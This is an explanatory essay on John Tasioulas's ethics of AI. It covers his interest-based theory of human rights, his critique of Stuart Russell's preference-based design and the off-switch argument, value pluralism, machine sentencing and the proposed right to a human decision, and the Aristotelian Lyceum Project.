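# John Tasioulas on AI ethics, human rights and democracy

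## His theory of human rights and his humanistic ethics for AI

John Tasioulas is a moral and legal philosopher who writes on human rights, punishment, international law and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He holds that people should judge AI by many distinct values, including human rights, dignity and democratic self-rule, rather than by how well it satisfies preferences. According to the University of Oxford's *John Tasioulas* profile, he earned his doctorate at Balliol College in 1996, taught at Glasgow and Oxford, and then held chairs at University College London and King's College London.

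Tasioulas was the first director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, from 2020 to 2025. The institute originated in a £150 million gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, according to the University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*. Edward Harcourt, a philosopher at Keble College, now directs it, as its *Institute team* page shows.

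Tasioulas spent about twenty years on the philosophy of human rights before he turned to AI, and most of what he says about AI draws on the moral theory he developed in that work.

### Human rights as moral rights

Human rights, in Tasioulas's sense, are moral rights that every human being has simply by being human, whether or not any law recognises them. That definition leaves open what makes something a right of this kind. In *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015) he answers with an argument in four steps:

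1. For all human beings in a given historical period, having some thing X serves a basic interest, such as health, physical security, autonomy, understanding, friendship, achievement or play.
2. In each person's case that interest is important enough, considered by itself, to justify placing duties on others to respect, protect or advance it.
3. Others can feasibly carry out those duties, given the settled facts of human nature and social life in that period.
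4. So every human being in that period has a right to X.

Torture is the easiest case. It harms a person's interests in life, health and freedom from pain, and damages the capacity to make decisions and form close relationships. Those interests are clearly important enough to give others a duty not to torture, and people can keep that duty.

Harder cases depend on step 2. A candidate who loses a job to a better candidate suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged them. An interest becomes a right only when it reaches the threshold for generating duties, and Tasioulas doubts that philosophers can offer any litmus test for where that threshold lies. Two people can therefore accept the whole scheme and still disagree about whether a newly proposed right exists.

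The interests in step 1 are objective, meaning that a person can have them without wanting them or knowing about them. There are several, and none can be reduced to another. Tasioulas therefore rejects the view that a good life is the same as pleasure or getting what one wants.

Tasioulas grounds human rights in both human interests and human dignity, the equal inherent value of each human being. He ties dignity to membership of a species with certain characteristic capacities, including language, memory and the ability to respond to reasons. A newborn baby and a person with advanced dementia therefore have as much dignity as a scientific genius. It isn't obvious why the capacities of a species should give worth to a member who lacks them, and he grants that the basis of dignity needs considerably more explanation.

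Tasioulas uses dignity to help explain why rights can't simply be traded off against one another. Most people think it wrong to torture one innocent person to save three others from torture. If all that mattered were fulfilling as many interests as possible, the torture would be justified. Tasioulas replies that human beings matter in themselves, so nobody may separate their interests from them and add those interests up. Rights also impose duties, and a duty excludes some of the reasons that would otherwise count against fulfilling it. But he accepts that a sufficiently terrible disaster can override a right.

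A rival school defines human rights by their political role. Tasioulas describes it in an interview with Nigel Warburton, *The best books on Human Rights*, and traces it to John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). For Rawls, a government that violates human rights loses its legitimacy at home, and if the violations are widespread and persistent, it becomes liable in principle to forcible intervention from abroad. Few wrongs could justify an invasion, so his list is short. It includes freedom from slavery and a right to subsistence, but not free speech or a right to work. Charles Beitz and Joseph Raz later also tied human rights to intervention or international concern, while Ronald Dworkin tied them to legitimacy. Rowan Cruft, in *Human Rights as Individualistically Justified*, makes the same distinction between rights that protect values distinctive of humanity and rights with a distinctive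 political function.

Tasioulas thinks Rawls conflates the question of whether a right exists with the question of what states, courts or foreign powers should do about it. He treats the first as a matter for ordinary moral reasoning and thinks the answer to the second may vary between societies. This distinction lets him say that companies, as well as states, can violate human rights. But it also requires him to defend his account of human rights as objectively true, whereas Rawls could defend his list without that claim because he asked only whether decent non-liberal societies could accept it for their own reasons.

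He is just as wary of people who stretch human rights to cover the whole of ethics. He told Warburton that he had heard people argue for saving the whale in terms of human rights, and that this had to be wrong. AI raises the same difficulty, since it affects the environment in ways that matter apart from any human interest. There are also values that nobody has a right to, such as solidarity, or the mercy that a convicted person may hope for but can't demand.

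### The charge against Stuart Russell

Tasioulas brought this outlook to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He complains that people in the field define ethics too narrowly. They reduce it to fairness between groups, so they ask whether facial recognition works equally well on darker skin but not whether anyone should deploy it at all. They treat it as a guide to personal conduct, with no bearing on institutions, or assume that ethical norms can't have the force of law. The AI researcher Kate Crawford has urged people to focus less on ethics and more on power. Tasioulas replies that her critique of power depends on equality, justice and democracy, which either are ethical values or need ethical values to defend them.

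His main target is preference-based utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most fulfils people's preferences, added together. He suspects that this is close to a default position among leading figures in AI. He adds that economists and governments hold a version that uses wealth as a stand-in for preferences because it is easier to measure. He gives no survey evidence for these claims. The only example he develops is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He writes that Russell appears to take it as axiomatic that the morally right act is whatever maximises the fulfilment of human preferences.

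Tasioulas considers the objections to that view fatal. If enough bloodthirsty Romans want to watch lions kill Christians, their preferences will at some point outweigh the Christians' preference to live, and the view then implies that the killing should go ahead. A right is supposed to prevent that result however large the crowd. Preferences are also an unreliable basis for ethics. Some express racism or sexism, some rest on false information, and others are adaptations to oppression, as when people who have never had a chance of schooling stop wanting it. Ethics has to include the question of what people should prefer, so their existing preferences can't settle what is right.

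The passage that Tasioulas cites doesn't state the view he attributes to Russell. In it, Russell explains that he uses the word "preferences" rather than "values" because it "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality". He doesn't plan to equip machines with ethics for resolving moral dilemmas. He thinks machines could get most such dilemmas wrong without catastrophe. He wants to design machines that don't accidentally destroy the human race.

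Yet the first of the three principles Russell restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the machine a single objective, to maximise the realisation of human preferences. A machine that affects more than one person can't do this without a rule for combining their preferences, and that rule will be a moral one whatever its designer calls it. The blogger turntrout, reviewing Russell's book from inside the AI safety community, also summarised the plan as aggregate preference utilitarianism for everyone on the planet. So Tasioulas misdescribes Russell's aim, but he is right about what the design leads to unless someone adds further constraints.

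Russell's best reply starts from the machine's uncertainty about what people prefer. In his design, the machine has to learn their preferences from their behaviour and continues to treat its estimate as incomplete. In *If We Succeed* (2022), which appeared in the same issue of the journal *Daedalus* as Tasioulas's essay, he reports that such a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off.

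Suppose an action is worth U to the human, and the machine doesn't know U. If the machine acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it proposes the action and lets the human decide, and the human judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive. The machine can then expect E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than either of the other values. For example, if there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 4 and asking first has an expected value of 7.

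Russell also doesn't take behaviour at face value. He says a machine that sees an official take bribes to pay for his children's education should learn that the man badly wants his children educated. It should then look for ways to help him that don't lower the well-being of others. Russell also defines preferences very broadly. They range over complete futures, so a person's wish to live under just laws counts as much as a taste for pizza. He acknowledges that several of the problems Tasioulas raises are unsolved, including the preferences of evil people and the danger that machines, like propagandists, will shape what people want.

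Uncertainty helps when a machine might misread what people want, but it doesn't help with the Romans, whose wants are clear. For them Russell needs a filter, and he suggests that machines may have to treat people differently when those people prefer others to suffer. The economist John Harsanyi, whose 1977 article Russell cites on this problem, excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. But Tasioulas's objection still holds, because whoever builds the filter has to decide which preferences deserve to count, and preferences can't settle that.

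The filter also doesn't solve the problem of numbers. In a well-known case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is suffering painful electric shocks in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. The viewers' preferences aren't malicious, but with enough viewers, their combined preferences would still outweigh his rescue.

### Pluralism and incommensurability

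Tasioulas calls his alternative a humanistic ethics. Its three features are pluralism, attention to procedures and participation. Pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to another. A good life can contain achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, fairness, charity and the common good. He concludes that no single master concept is enough for AI ethics. Trustworthiness, which is common in policy documents, cannot be that concept because a system deserves trust only if it already complies with more basic values.

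Tasioulas goes further and says that values can be incommensurable. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is the choice of an occupation. Teaching may suit a particular person better than surgery, but there may still be no single profession that is best for that person, all things considered. There may only be a small group of eligible ones, each no worse than the rest.

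The standard argument against calling the eligible options tied is the small-improvement argument, which philosophers associate with Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang. It can be illustrated with a different person, for whom neither teaching nor surgery is the better career. If the two careers were exactly as good as each other, any slight improvement to the teaching job, such as taking ten minutes off the journey to work, would make it better than surgery. But ten minutes on a train doesn't settle whether someone should become a teacher or a surgeon. So the two careers aren't equally good, even though neither is better.

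Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took this as the mark of incommensurability and concluded that such options can't be compared. Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they can, and that being "on a par" is a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. A sceptic can reject both conclusions and reply that one career may be better even though the chooser can't tell which. The difficulty would then come from the chooser's ignorance and not from a special fact about value. This reply is strongest when the facts about each career are hard to find, and weaker when someone knows both lives well and still finds that the shorter journey doesn't settle the choice.

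If the argument works, it counts against optimising systems that give every option a single score. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so a system that rates surgery at 0.731 and teaching at 0.729 ranks two options that have no true ranking. Adding Russell's kind of uncertainty doesn't help, because a 60 per cent probability that surgery is better still assumes there is a fact about which is better.

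Optimisation can still be useful even if the argument is right. A program can discard every option that is worse than another and return the rest, as engineers who work with several objectives at once already do. But they have to be careful with sequences of choices. A person who swaps the improved teaching job for surgery, and later swaps surgery for the original teaching job, ends up worse off than at the start, though each swap was permissible. A system that treats each choice in isolation would allow this.

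The argument also doesn't establish how common such cases are, which matters in practice. Tasioulas thinks they are common in public decisions. He disagrees with *Noise* (2021), in which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue for reducing unwanted variation in human judgement. He says they treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and so leave out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. When judges weigh those considerations too, two of them may reach different decisions without either making a mistake, so some of what looks like noise is acceptable variation. This doesn't excuse variation that has nothing to do with how judges weigh values, such as a judge being harsher before lunch.

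### Procedures and participation

People care about how a decision is made as well as what it achieves, and Tasioulas gives two reasons for this. The first depends on incommensurability. When several options are eligible, a person expresses and develops their character by choosing among them, and would lose that opportunity if a machine chose for them. The second reason applies even where there is one correct answer. Tasioulas compares criminal sentencing with cancer diagnosis to argue that human decision-makers can still matter in such cases. A defendant may be owed reasons that a person can follow, from someone who can answer for the decision.

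Defenders of preferences can reply that if people want human judges, their preferences already include the procedure, and a machine of Russell's kind would learn this. Tasioulas would answer that people want a human judge because they see something valuable in having one, and that it would remain valuable even if an advertising campaign talked them out of wanting it. The two positions agree about most cases but disagree about whether a human judge would still be valuable after such a campaign.

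Participation follows from his account of flourishing, which he takes largely from Raz. On this account, to flourish is to engage successfully in worthwhile activities, and pleasant experience alone is not enough. Tasioulas asks readers to imagine a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. The citizens would feel content without having done anything. He therefore wants AI to support work and democratic participation rather than replace them.

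The drug is a better objection to theories of pleasure than to theories of preference, since most people would prefer not to live that way. The harder case is someone who has thought about it and prefers to be idle and comfortable while machines do everything. Tasioulas has to say that this person is missing something good, which will strike some readers as paternalistic. His theory of rights softens this, because it counts freedom itself as a basic interest, so people may have a right to make choices that leave them worse off overall. Russell worries about such a life more than the essay suggests. He describes a future in which people grow feebler as machines take over running civilisation, and he fears that people would choose it because exertion is tiring.

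### Value Kaleidoscope

Tasioulas has also helped to build pluralism into a working system. His publications listed by the University of Oxford include *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), a paper by Taylor Sorensen, Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang and colleagues that appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The team worried that a model trained on many people's judgements would settle on their average and lose the conflict between values. For example, someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings is caught between honesty and friendship, and a single verdict of "acceptable" hides that conflict.

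They had OpenAI's GPT-4 generate the values, rights and duties at stake in 31,000 situations written by people, 218,000 in all. Human annotators judged the results high quality 91 per cent of the time. The team then trained a smaller open model, Kaleido, on these results. Given a situation, Kaleido lists the relevant values, rights and duties, with an explanation of each and an assessment of whether it counts for or against the act. People who compared the two models' lists preferred Kaleido's and found them more accurate and broader.

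The ratings show that people find the listed considerations sensible, but they can't show that the list is complete, and a value that GPT-4 tended to overlook would also be missing from the training data. Still, the format suits Tasioulas's theory better than a score would, because it shows the conflict to whoever has to decide.

Later work on pluralistic alignment has mostly gone in another direction. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguished models that present the range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular outlook, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found far more variety in their preferences than in the responses of 21 language models.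 Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models give very similar answers even to open-ended questions.

Most of this research concerns disagreement between people. Tasioulas's pluralism would hold even if everyone agreed about everything, because a single person choosing between honesty and a friend's feelings faces two values that can't be reduced to one. A model could reproduce the spread of public opinion exactly and still treat each opinion as a preference to count.

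## Criminal sentencing by machine and the right to a human decision

Tasioulas has applied his view of procedures most fully to the criminal courts. Even if a machine sentenced offenders more accurately and consistently than judges do, he thinks something of value could be lost. He first argued this in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he sorts the moral questions about AI under five headings whose initials spell FIRST:

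- **Functionality:** does the system achieve a worthwhile goal reliably, at reasonable cost and without violating moral norms along the way?
- **Inherent significance:** does it matter in itself that a machine does this and not a person?
- **Rights and responsibilities:** could the system have any of its own, in morality or in law?
- **Side-effects:** what else will happen as a result, such as unemployment or the loss of human skills?
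- **Threats:** could someone build such a system for a bad purpose, or sabotage one built for a good purpose?

Most of the controversy over machines in criminal justice concerns functionality. COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used in sentencing, predicts whether an offender will reoffend within two years. Tasioulas reports that it was right about 70 per cent of the time, but wrongly labelled black offenders high-risk twice as often as white ones. Better engineering might fix a fault like that, but the question of inherent significance would remain even if engineers fixed every such fault.

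Tasioulas thinks a human presence matters most when a decision has serious consequences for someone and depends on an evaluation of that person, such as a judgment of what they deserve. His examples include a job-seeker who applies for months without anyone ever reading an application and, more gravely, criminal sentencing. He suggests that a decision about someone's liberty should come from an agent who can take responsibility for it and understand the offender's plight as a fellow human being. The offender can then demand that person's reasons. A human presence isn't always welcome, however. An elderly person who needs help in the bath may find a robot less embarrassing than a carer. Tasioulas also asks whether the worry about machines making such decisions is only nostalgia.

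Mercy is a concrete example of this worry. Where the law allows a range of sentences, a judge who hopes an offender has truly repented may choose a lenient one. Tasioulas compares this to a gift from one person to another. A program could produce the same sentence, but it would not be a gift from a person.

Tasioulas contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where he thinks the human factor may matter little or not at all. A patient wants the scan read correctly and may not care who or what reads it. In his 2022 version of the comparison, he held that sentencing calls for reciprocity between fellow citizens as well as intelligible reasons and accountability. In the 2019 paper, he says it's intelligible to give weight to the human factor even if this makes sentences less sound overall.

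The contrast between diagnosis and sentencing works because a diagnosis answers a factual question, and the right answer doesn't depend on who gives it, whereas a criminal sentence is something one party does to another and expresses condemnation. But medicine also includes decisions that resemble sentencing, such as whether a frail patient should have a gruelling course of treatment. Tasioulas begins *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One prescribes to slaves without explanation, while the other talks with free patients and treats them only once they consent. Criminal justice also includes some predictions that resemble diagnosis, and Tasioulas allows prediction a larger role in bail than in sentencing.

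### Noise between judges

Advocates of machine judges often start by arguing that human judges are inconsistent. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three forms of "noise", or unwanted variability. A judge may decide differently after a football defeat, some judges may be harsher than others on average, and different judges may be harsh towards different groups. Their most striking example is the American asylum system, where applications were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would end this variability because the same code gives the same answer in identical cases.

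In 2022, Tasioulas replied that incommensurable values make some of this variation acceptable. The 2023 chapter makes this reply more exact by distinguishing two kinds of variation. Suppose the law permits between three and four years in prison for a certain burglary. A judge who imposes six years has departed from the law. But if two judges impose three and four years for identical burglaries, both have applied the law correctly, and there is no mistake for an algorithm to remove.

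The second burglar can still complain of spending an extra year in prison because of which judge was on duty. Tasioulas concedes that intuitions differ about whether this is a moral defect, and for the sake of argument he counts equal treatment as part of the rule of law. In 2022 he also left open whether consistency or judicial latitude should prevail. His reply allows for a merciful judge, but he doesn't say how much latitude that judge should have. It also can't justify the asylum figures, because reasonable disagreement about similar groups of applicants can't account for a range of 5 to 88 per cent.

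Tasioulas also objects to the assumption in *Noise* that judges who may depart from rules will decide similar cases inconsistently. A judge may depart from a rule to avoid an injustice that the rule's makers didn't foresee, a practice lawyers call equity. If judges reliably recognise the reasons for doing so, they will still treat similar cases alike.

Sunstein's claim holds for a fixed formula, but a language model that selects its words partly at random can produce different criminal sentences from the same case file.

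### Results and reasons

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would judge a machine entirely by its results. He proposes a legal version of the Turing test, in which a panel of expert lawyers reads judgments by the machine and by human judges. If the panel finds the machine's judgments at least as persuasive, he thinks it is fit in principle to replace a judge. Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the courts, similarly considers it a fallacy to assume that machines must copy human methods. On this approach, a machine doesn't have to be guided by legal rules, as long as its decisions conform to them.

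Tasioulas answers using assumptions that favour the machine. He sets mercy and democracy aside and adopts a "thin" conception of the rule of law, which covers only formal and procedural requirements taken from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must act in accordance with them, which Fuller called congruence. A machine might achieve congruence better than a judge, because it never tires and can't take bribes.

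Tasioulas argues that congruence matters because people rely on the law when they decide what to do. They can step back from their impulses, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and follow their own judgement. He calls this capacity rational autonomy and treats it as a vital part of human dignity. When officials ignore the announced law, they frustrate plans that people based on it.

Tasioulas then asks whether a decision-maker must have rational autonomy to respect it fully in others. The machines he has in mind don't have it, because someone else sets their goals. In the chapter's abstract, he lists the neglected values as explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He doesn't think these values alone settle whether courts should use such machines.

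Volokh could accept this account of why congruence matters and still reject the conclusion. People can plan their lives around a machine's decisions if it reliably applies the announced rules. They would lose a relationship with the person who judges them, but Tasioulas needs a further argument to show that they are owed that relationship.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's experiment in *Judge AI* (2025) shows how the two standards can diverge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had previously given to US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetically they presented the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern. The model therefore did better on congruence. Whether it did worse in some other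 way depends on whether the judges' sympathy was mercy or bias, and a defender of human judges can't assume it was mercy.

### The proposed right

In 2024 Tasioulas and Josiah Ober, a Stanford political theorist who studies ancient Greece, proposed a new human right, the right to a human decision. It concerns decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, duties or basic interests. Their examples include hiring, prison sentences, loans, welfare benefits, university places and priority for medical treatment.

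The right bars AI from making some of these decisions at all. AI may make others, provided that the people affected can either choose a human decision instead or appeal to a human afterwards.

Ober and Tasioulas leave it to democratic publics, with help from experts in law, medicine and other fields, to decide which of their examples belong under the ban and which need only an opt-out or an appeal. They expect societies to differ. They think AI should generally assist judges rather than replace them, but they don't call for excluding AI judges from every case. So a country that let a machine pass sentence, subject to appeal before a human judge, wouldn't necessarily violate the right as they define it.

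They base the right on explanation, accountability and solidarity. A litigant wants to know the reasons that actually produced the decision. Lex Machina, a program that predicts patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers, relies on facts such as the judge's name and the sum at stake, which couldn't justify a verdict. A human judge is also accountable for considering the particular case, whereas the officials who installed a machine are accountable only for installing it. Finally, a judge shares the human condition with the defendant. A judge who shows mercy to an offender with an abusive childhood may feel that, with worse luck, they could have been in the offender's position.

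The argument from explanation is the weakest of these. A language model can give reasons in plain English. Those reasons may not be what produced its answer, but some human judges also decide first and find a justification later. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that courts require reasons mainly to restrain human judges, who care about their reputation, their colleagues' approval and the risk of an unpleasant review. These pressures have no effect on a program. That weakens the case for demanding explanations from machines, but it supports Tasioulas's argument about accountability.

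Only the argument from solidarity is meant to hold against any future machine. Ober and Tasioulas consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full range of human intellectual abilities. They call it far-fetched that such a system would have consciousness and rational autonomy, but argue that even if it did, it would be an outsider to human life.

Solidarity is difficult to turn into a right, however. By Tasioulas's test for rights, each person's interest in having a human judge must be weighty enough to impose a duty on others. A defendant whose judge is careless and hostile has still received a human decision, so the right can guarantee only the possibility of solidarity, and it isn't clear that an interest in that possibility is weighty enough. Ober and Tasioulas acknowledge that their case is not conclusive.

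### The right in law

Ober and Tasioulas propose a new right, but they think regulation based on rights is incomplete. They draw on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who describes China's model of digital regulation as driven by the state, America's by the market and the European Union's by rights. They grant that this is a simplification, and think each model exaggerates something worthwhile.

They argue that the Chinese model gives the state too much power over citizens, in politics and in how people run their own lives. The American model gives too much weight to wealth, which is valuable only for what it secures, such as health and understanding, and neglects how wealth is distributed.

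They find two problems with the European model. Justifying rights requires an account of human flourishing, so a list of rights can't be the foundation of ethics. Rights also leave out much that matters, such as the patience and kindness people want in a carer, or an unspoiled landscape that deserves protection although nobody has a right to it. A defendant has no right to mercy either, but a right to a human decision would at least put the case before someone who can show mercy.

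Support for the idea crosses Bradford's divisions. *The right to human decision* lists China, the United States and the European Union among those that have endorsed some form of it, along with the African Union, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay.

The best-known legal version of the right to a human decision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As adopted, it makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

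Article 22 also wouldn't protect a convicted burglar, because the regulation doesn't cover the processing of data to prosecute or punish crime. A separate directive covers this, and it allows national law to authorise automated decisions if the person can at least obtain human intervention. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 says that AI shouldn't replace judges in making the final decision, but a preamble gives defendants no enforceable right. Ober and Tasioulas's right could go further, since it would bar some automated decisions altogether.

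In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Yuval Shany (2023), an international lawyer at the Hebrew University, reviews the justifications people gave when they sought recognition for earlier new rights, and considers whether the arguments for a right to a human decision fit the pattern. He offers no new theory of how human rights should be justified, according to the notice of a seminar that Tasioulas co-hosted (University of Oxford, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, 2023). Shany's method can indicate whether the right is ready for legal recognition, but it can't establish that people already have it morally, which is what Tasioulas wants to show.

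Shany also argues, in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, that the right to a human decision is hard to connect to existing rights such as privacy, free expression and due process. Lawyers would therefore have to create a new right, and many of them fear that adding rights will devalue those that exist. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, recommends starting with informal standards that don't bind states.

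The United Nations has so far been more cautious. On 6 October 2026, its Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution on AI alone, without a vote. According to Shany's summary in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the preamble promotes "meaningful human oversight" alongside explainability, accountability and effective remedies. The Swiss broadcaster La Télé, in *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), carried an agency report that the resolution also requires a human to check any decision involving AI.

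Such a requirement would apply to more decisions than Ober and Tasioulas's right, but it would give the individual less power, since an official can oversee a sentencing machine even if the defendant can't refuse it or have a judge decide the case afresh. The Council's resolutions also aren't legally binding on states.

### Slow courts, rubber stamps and willing defendants

A right to a human judge does little for someone who can't get a hearing. Tasioulas cites a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. In 2019 he wrote that it would be perverse to deny people a useful robot tutor or doctor for the sake of an ideal human service they will never receive. The same reasoning counts against banning machine judges wherever the realistic alternative is years in custody awaiting trial. An opt-out would serve these defendants better than a ban, because those who wanted a quick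 decision could have one. But if the wait for a human judge were still several years, poor defendants would have little real choice.

Human judges also make harmful errors. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used records from New York City to simulate bail decisions by an algorithm. They estimated that it could cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Tasioulas can reply that bail involves more than prediction, but he would still have to explain why a better procedure is worth so many people's liberty. His most promising answer is to let judges use the predictions but make the decisions themselves.

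That answer fails if the judge approves whatever the machine proposes. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which could exclude decisions that a person merely signs. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score.

Tasioulas's argument requires more than a judge's signature on a machine's proposed sentence. If accountability means that someone has considered the case and chosen the outcome for reasons, the judge needs enough time, access to the file and real freedom to disagree. This would be hard to check from outside, because a judge who accepts every proposal may be deferring to the machine or may agree with it. *The right to human decision* warns that hybrid decision-making will make the distinction even harder to draw.

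Evidence on public attitudes only partly supports Tasioulas. In the Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), 56 per cent of American adults considered automated risk scores unacceptable in parole decisions. A larger share, 68 per cent, objected to automated scoring of consumers' finances, so opposition wasn't strongest where liberty was at stake.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which people rated the fairness of proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Overall, they rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank, and in some versions disappeared, when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret. The gap seemed to come from doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness, not from a belief that a machine couldn't understand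 the litigant's perspective.

Tasioulas doesn't think public opinion determines what is valuable, so these results don't refute him. But he introduces the contrast between sentencing and diagnosis as intuitive, and many people who share that intuition may hold it because of doubts that better machines could overcome.

Some defendants will prefer to be sentenced by a machine. A person who expects prejudice from the local judges might reasonably choose a program with a good record. Shany notes in a 2025 paper that people may even claim a right to access AI where it serves them better, for instance in health care. A ban on machine sentencing conflicts with the wishes of defendants who would prefer it, whereas a right to opt out lets them choose.

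Tasioulas could defend a ban by saying that a criminal sentence concerns all citizens, not only the defendant, because a court condemns the offender in their name. That is plausible, but it changes the claim by treating human judgement as a common good, like an unspoiled landscape, that a society may protect whether or not the defendant has a right to it.

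## The Lyceum Project: Aristotle, work and democratic self-rule

The right to a human decision comes at the end of a longer argument about how people should live with AI. In the white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas argue that the fourth-century BC Greek philosopher Aristotle offers the best framework for the ethics of AI. They released the paper on 17 June 2024 as part of the Lyceum Project, named after Aristotle's school in Athens.

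Three days later, more than 440 people met near the site of the school for a conference on the same theme. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*, the institute organised the conference with partners at Stanford and in Greece, and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, supported holding a global conference on AI ethics in Athens every year. The Lyceum Project held another conference in Athens in June 2025, on children and AI.

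### From human nature to politics

The argument starts from Aristotle's view of human nature. He classed humans with bees and ants as political animals because all three depend on goods they produce together. But humans also reason about right and wrong and discuss their reasons in language. Ober and Tasioulas therefore single out the capacities for sociability, reason and communication.

They then connect these capacities with flourishing. For Aristotle, people flourish through activity guided by reason and virtue, so they need the freedom to exercise all three capacities. Because nobody can do this alone, a political community exists to provide the material conditions, education and institutions that enable every member to flourish as a free and equal citizen. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that the community should be democratic, because governing together is itself an exercise of the three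 capacities.

On this view, ethics is about what technology is for as well as what it mustn't do. They recall a lecture at Oxford in which Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, described how his AlphaFold system could help researchers develop malaria vaccines. Towards the end, he said he would turn to ethical issues such as privacy. They reply that the lecture had been about ethics from the start, since health and scientific understanding are among the great human goods.

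Aristotle didn't think that everyone should take part in politics, because he believed that women were unfit to deliberate about the common good and that some people were slaves by nature. Ober and Tasioulas call these views "grotesquely mistaken" but think the framework still holds without them. They also reject his preference for a life of intellectual contemplation, because they think a good life can take many forms.

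Ober and Tasioulas reject the Rawlsian view that the state should stay neutral because citizens of modern states disagree about what makes a life good. They think that all humans share a nature, that people can learn about it from other cultures as well as from biology, and that any account of it is open to revision. A shared nature leaves room for variety. A research scientist and a care worker can both live well, and one society may choose a more pastoral life than another.

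This reply is convincing for the three capacities, which few cultures would dispute, but little follows from those capacities alone. To reach a policy on automation, for example, the two authors have to rank achievement above passive enjoyment, and many people would reject that ranking. They also say that their conception of human nature already includes judgments about what is good for people. This answers the charge that they derive values from bare facts, but then people who disagree about values will probably disagree about human nature too.

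Brendan McCord, chair of the Cosmos Institute, which helped to fund the white paper, raised a different worry at the conference. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he agreed that liberal societies need Aristotle's idea of an active life. But he thought his hosts undervalued markets, which have freed people from drudgery and sickness and given them leisure. His main fear was "soft despotism", in which a protective state or a stream of algorithmic suggestions gradually makes people passive.

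Ober and Tasioulas do call the market invaluable for economic freedom and for directing scarce resources, so the disagreement about markets is partly one of emphasis. They answer the fear of despotism by arguing that virtue requires free choice, so a state can't force anyone to live well. They place themselves in the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz, who saw freedom as part of flourishing.

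A state can promote an ideal without forcing anyone to live by it. Yet if it restricts automation to protect achievement at work, customers who would have preferred a cheaper service pay for an ideal they may not share. Liberals like Mill and Raz can accept that. A state that stays neutral between ideals of the good life would need another reason for the restriction, such as fairness to workers who would lose their jobs.

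### Intelligent tools and natural slaves

Ober and Tasioulas want people to develop AI as an intelligent tool that extends human activity rather than systematically replacing it. People would still decide which ends are worth pursuing and which means are acceptable. Bronze casting, for instance, gave sculptors new forms of art but left the sculpting to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described AI systems as "intelligent tools, not colleagues", and Ober and Tasioulas add that these systems aren't friends, lovers or fellow citizens either.

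McCord accepts the term but warns that tools aren't neutral, because people come to depend on them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, even writing has a drawback, since people who rely on it exercise their memories less.

The argument against building anything more than a tool comes from Aristotle's defence of slavery. In the *Politics*, he remarks that master craftsmen would need no assistants if shuttles could weave by themselves. Since shuttles couldn't, somebody had to do the work. Aristotle didn't want citizens to do it, because he thought working under another person's direction prevented people from developing virtue. He supposed that some people could follow reasons but not deliberate for themselves, and that they were better off with a master.

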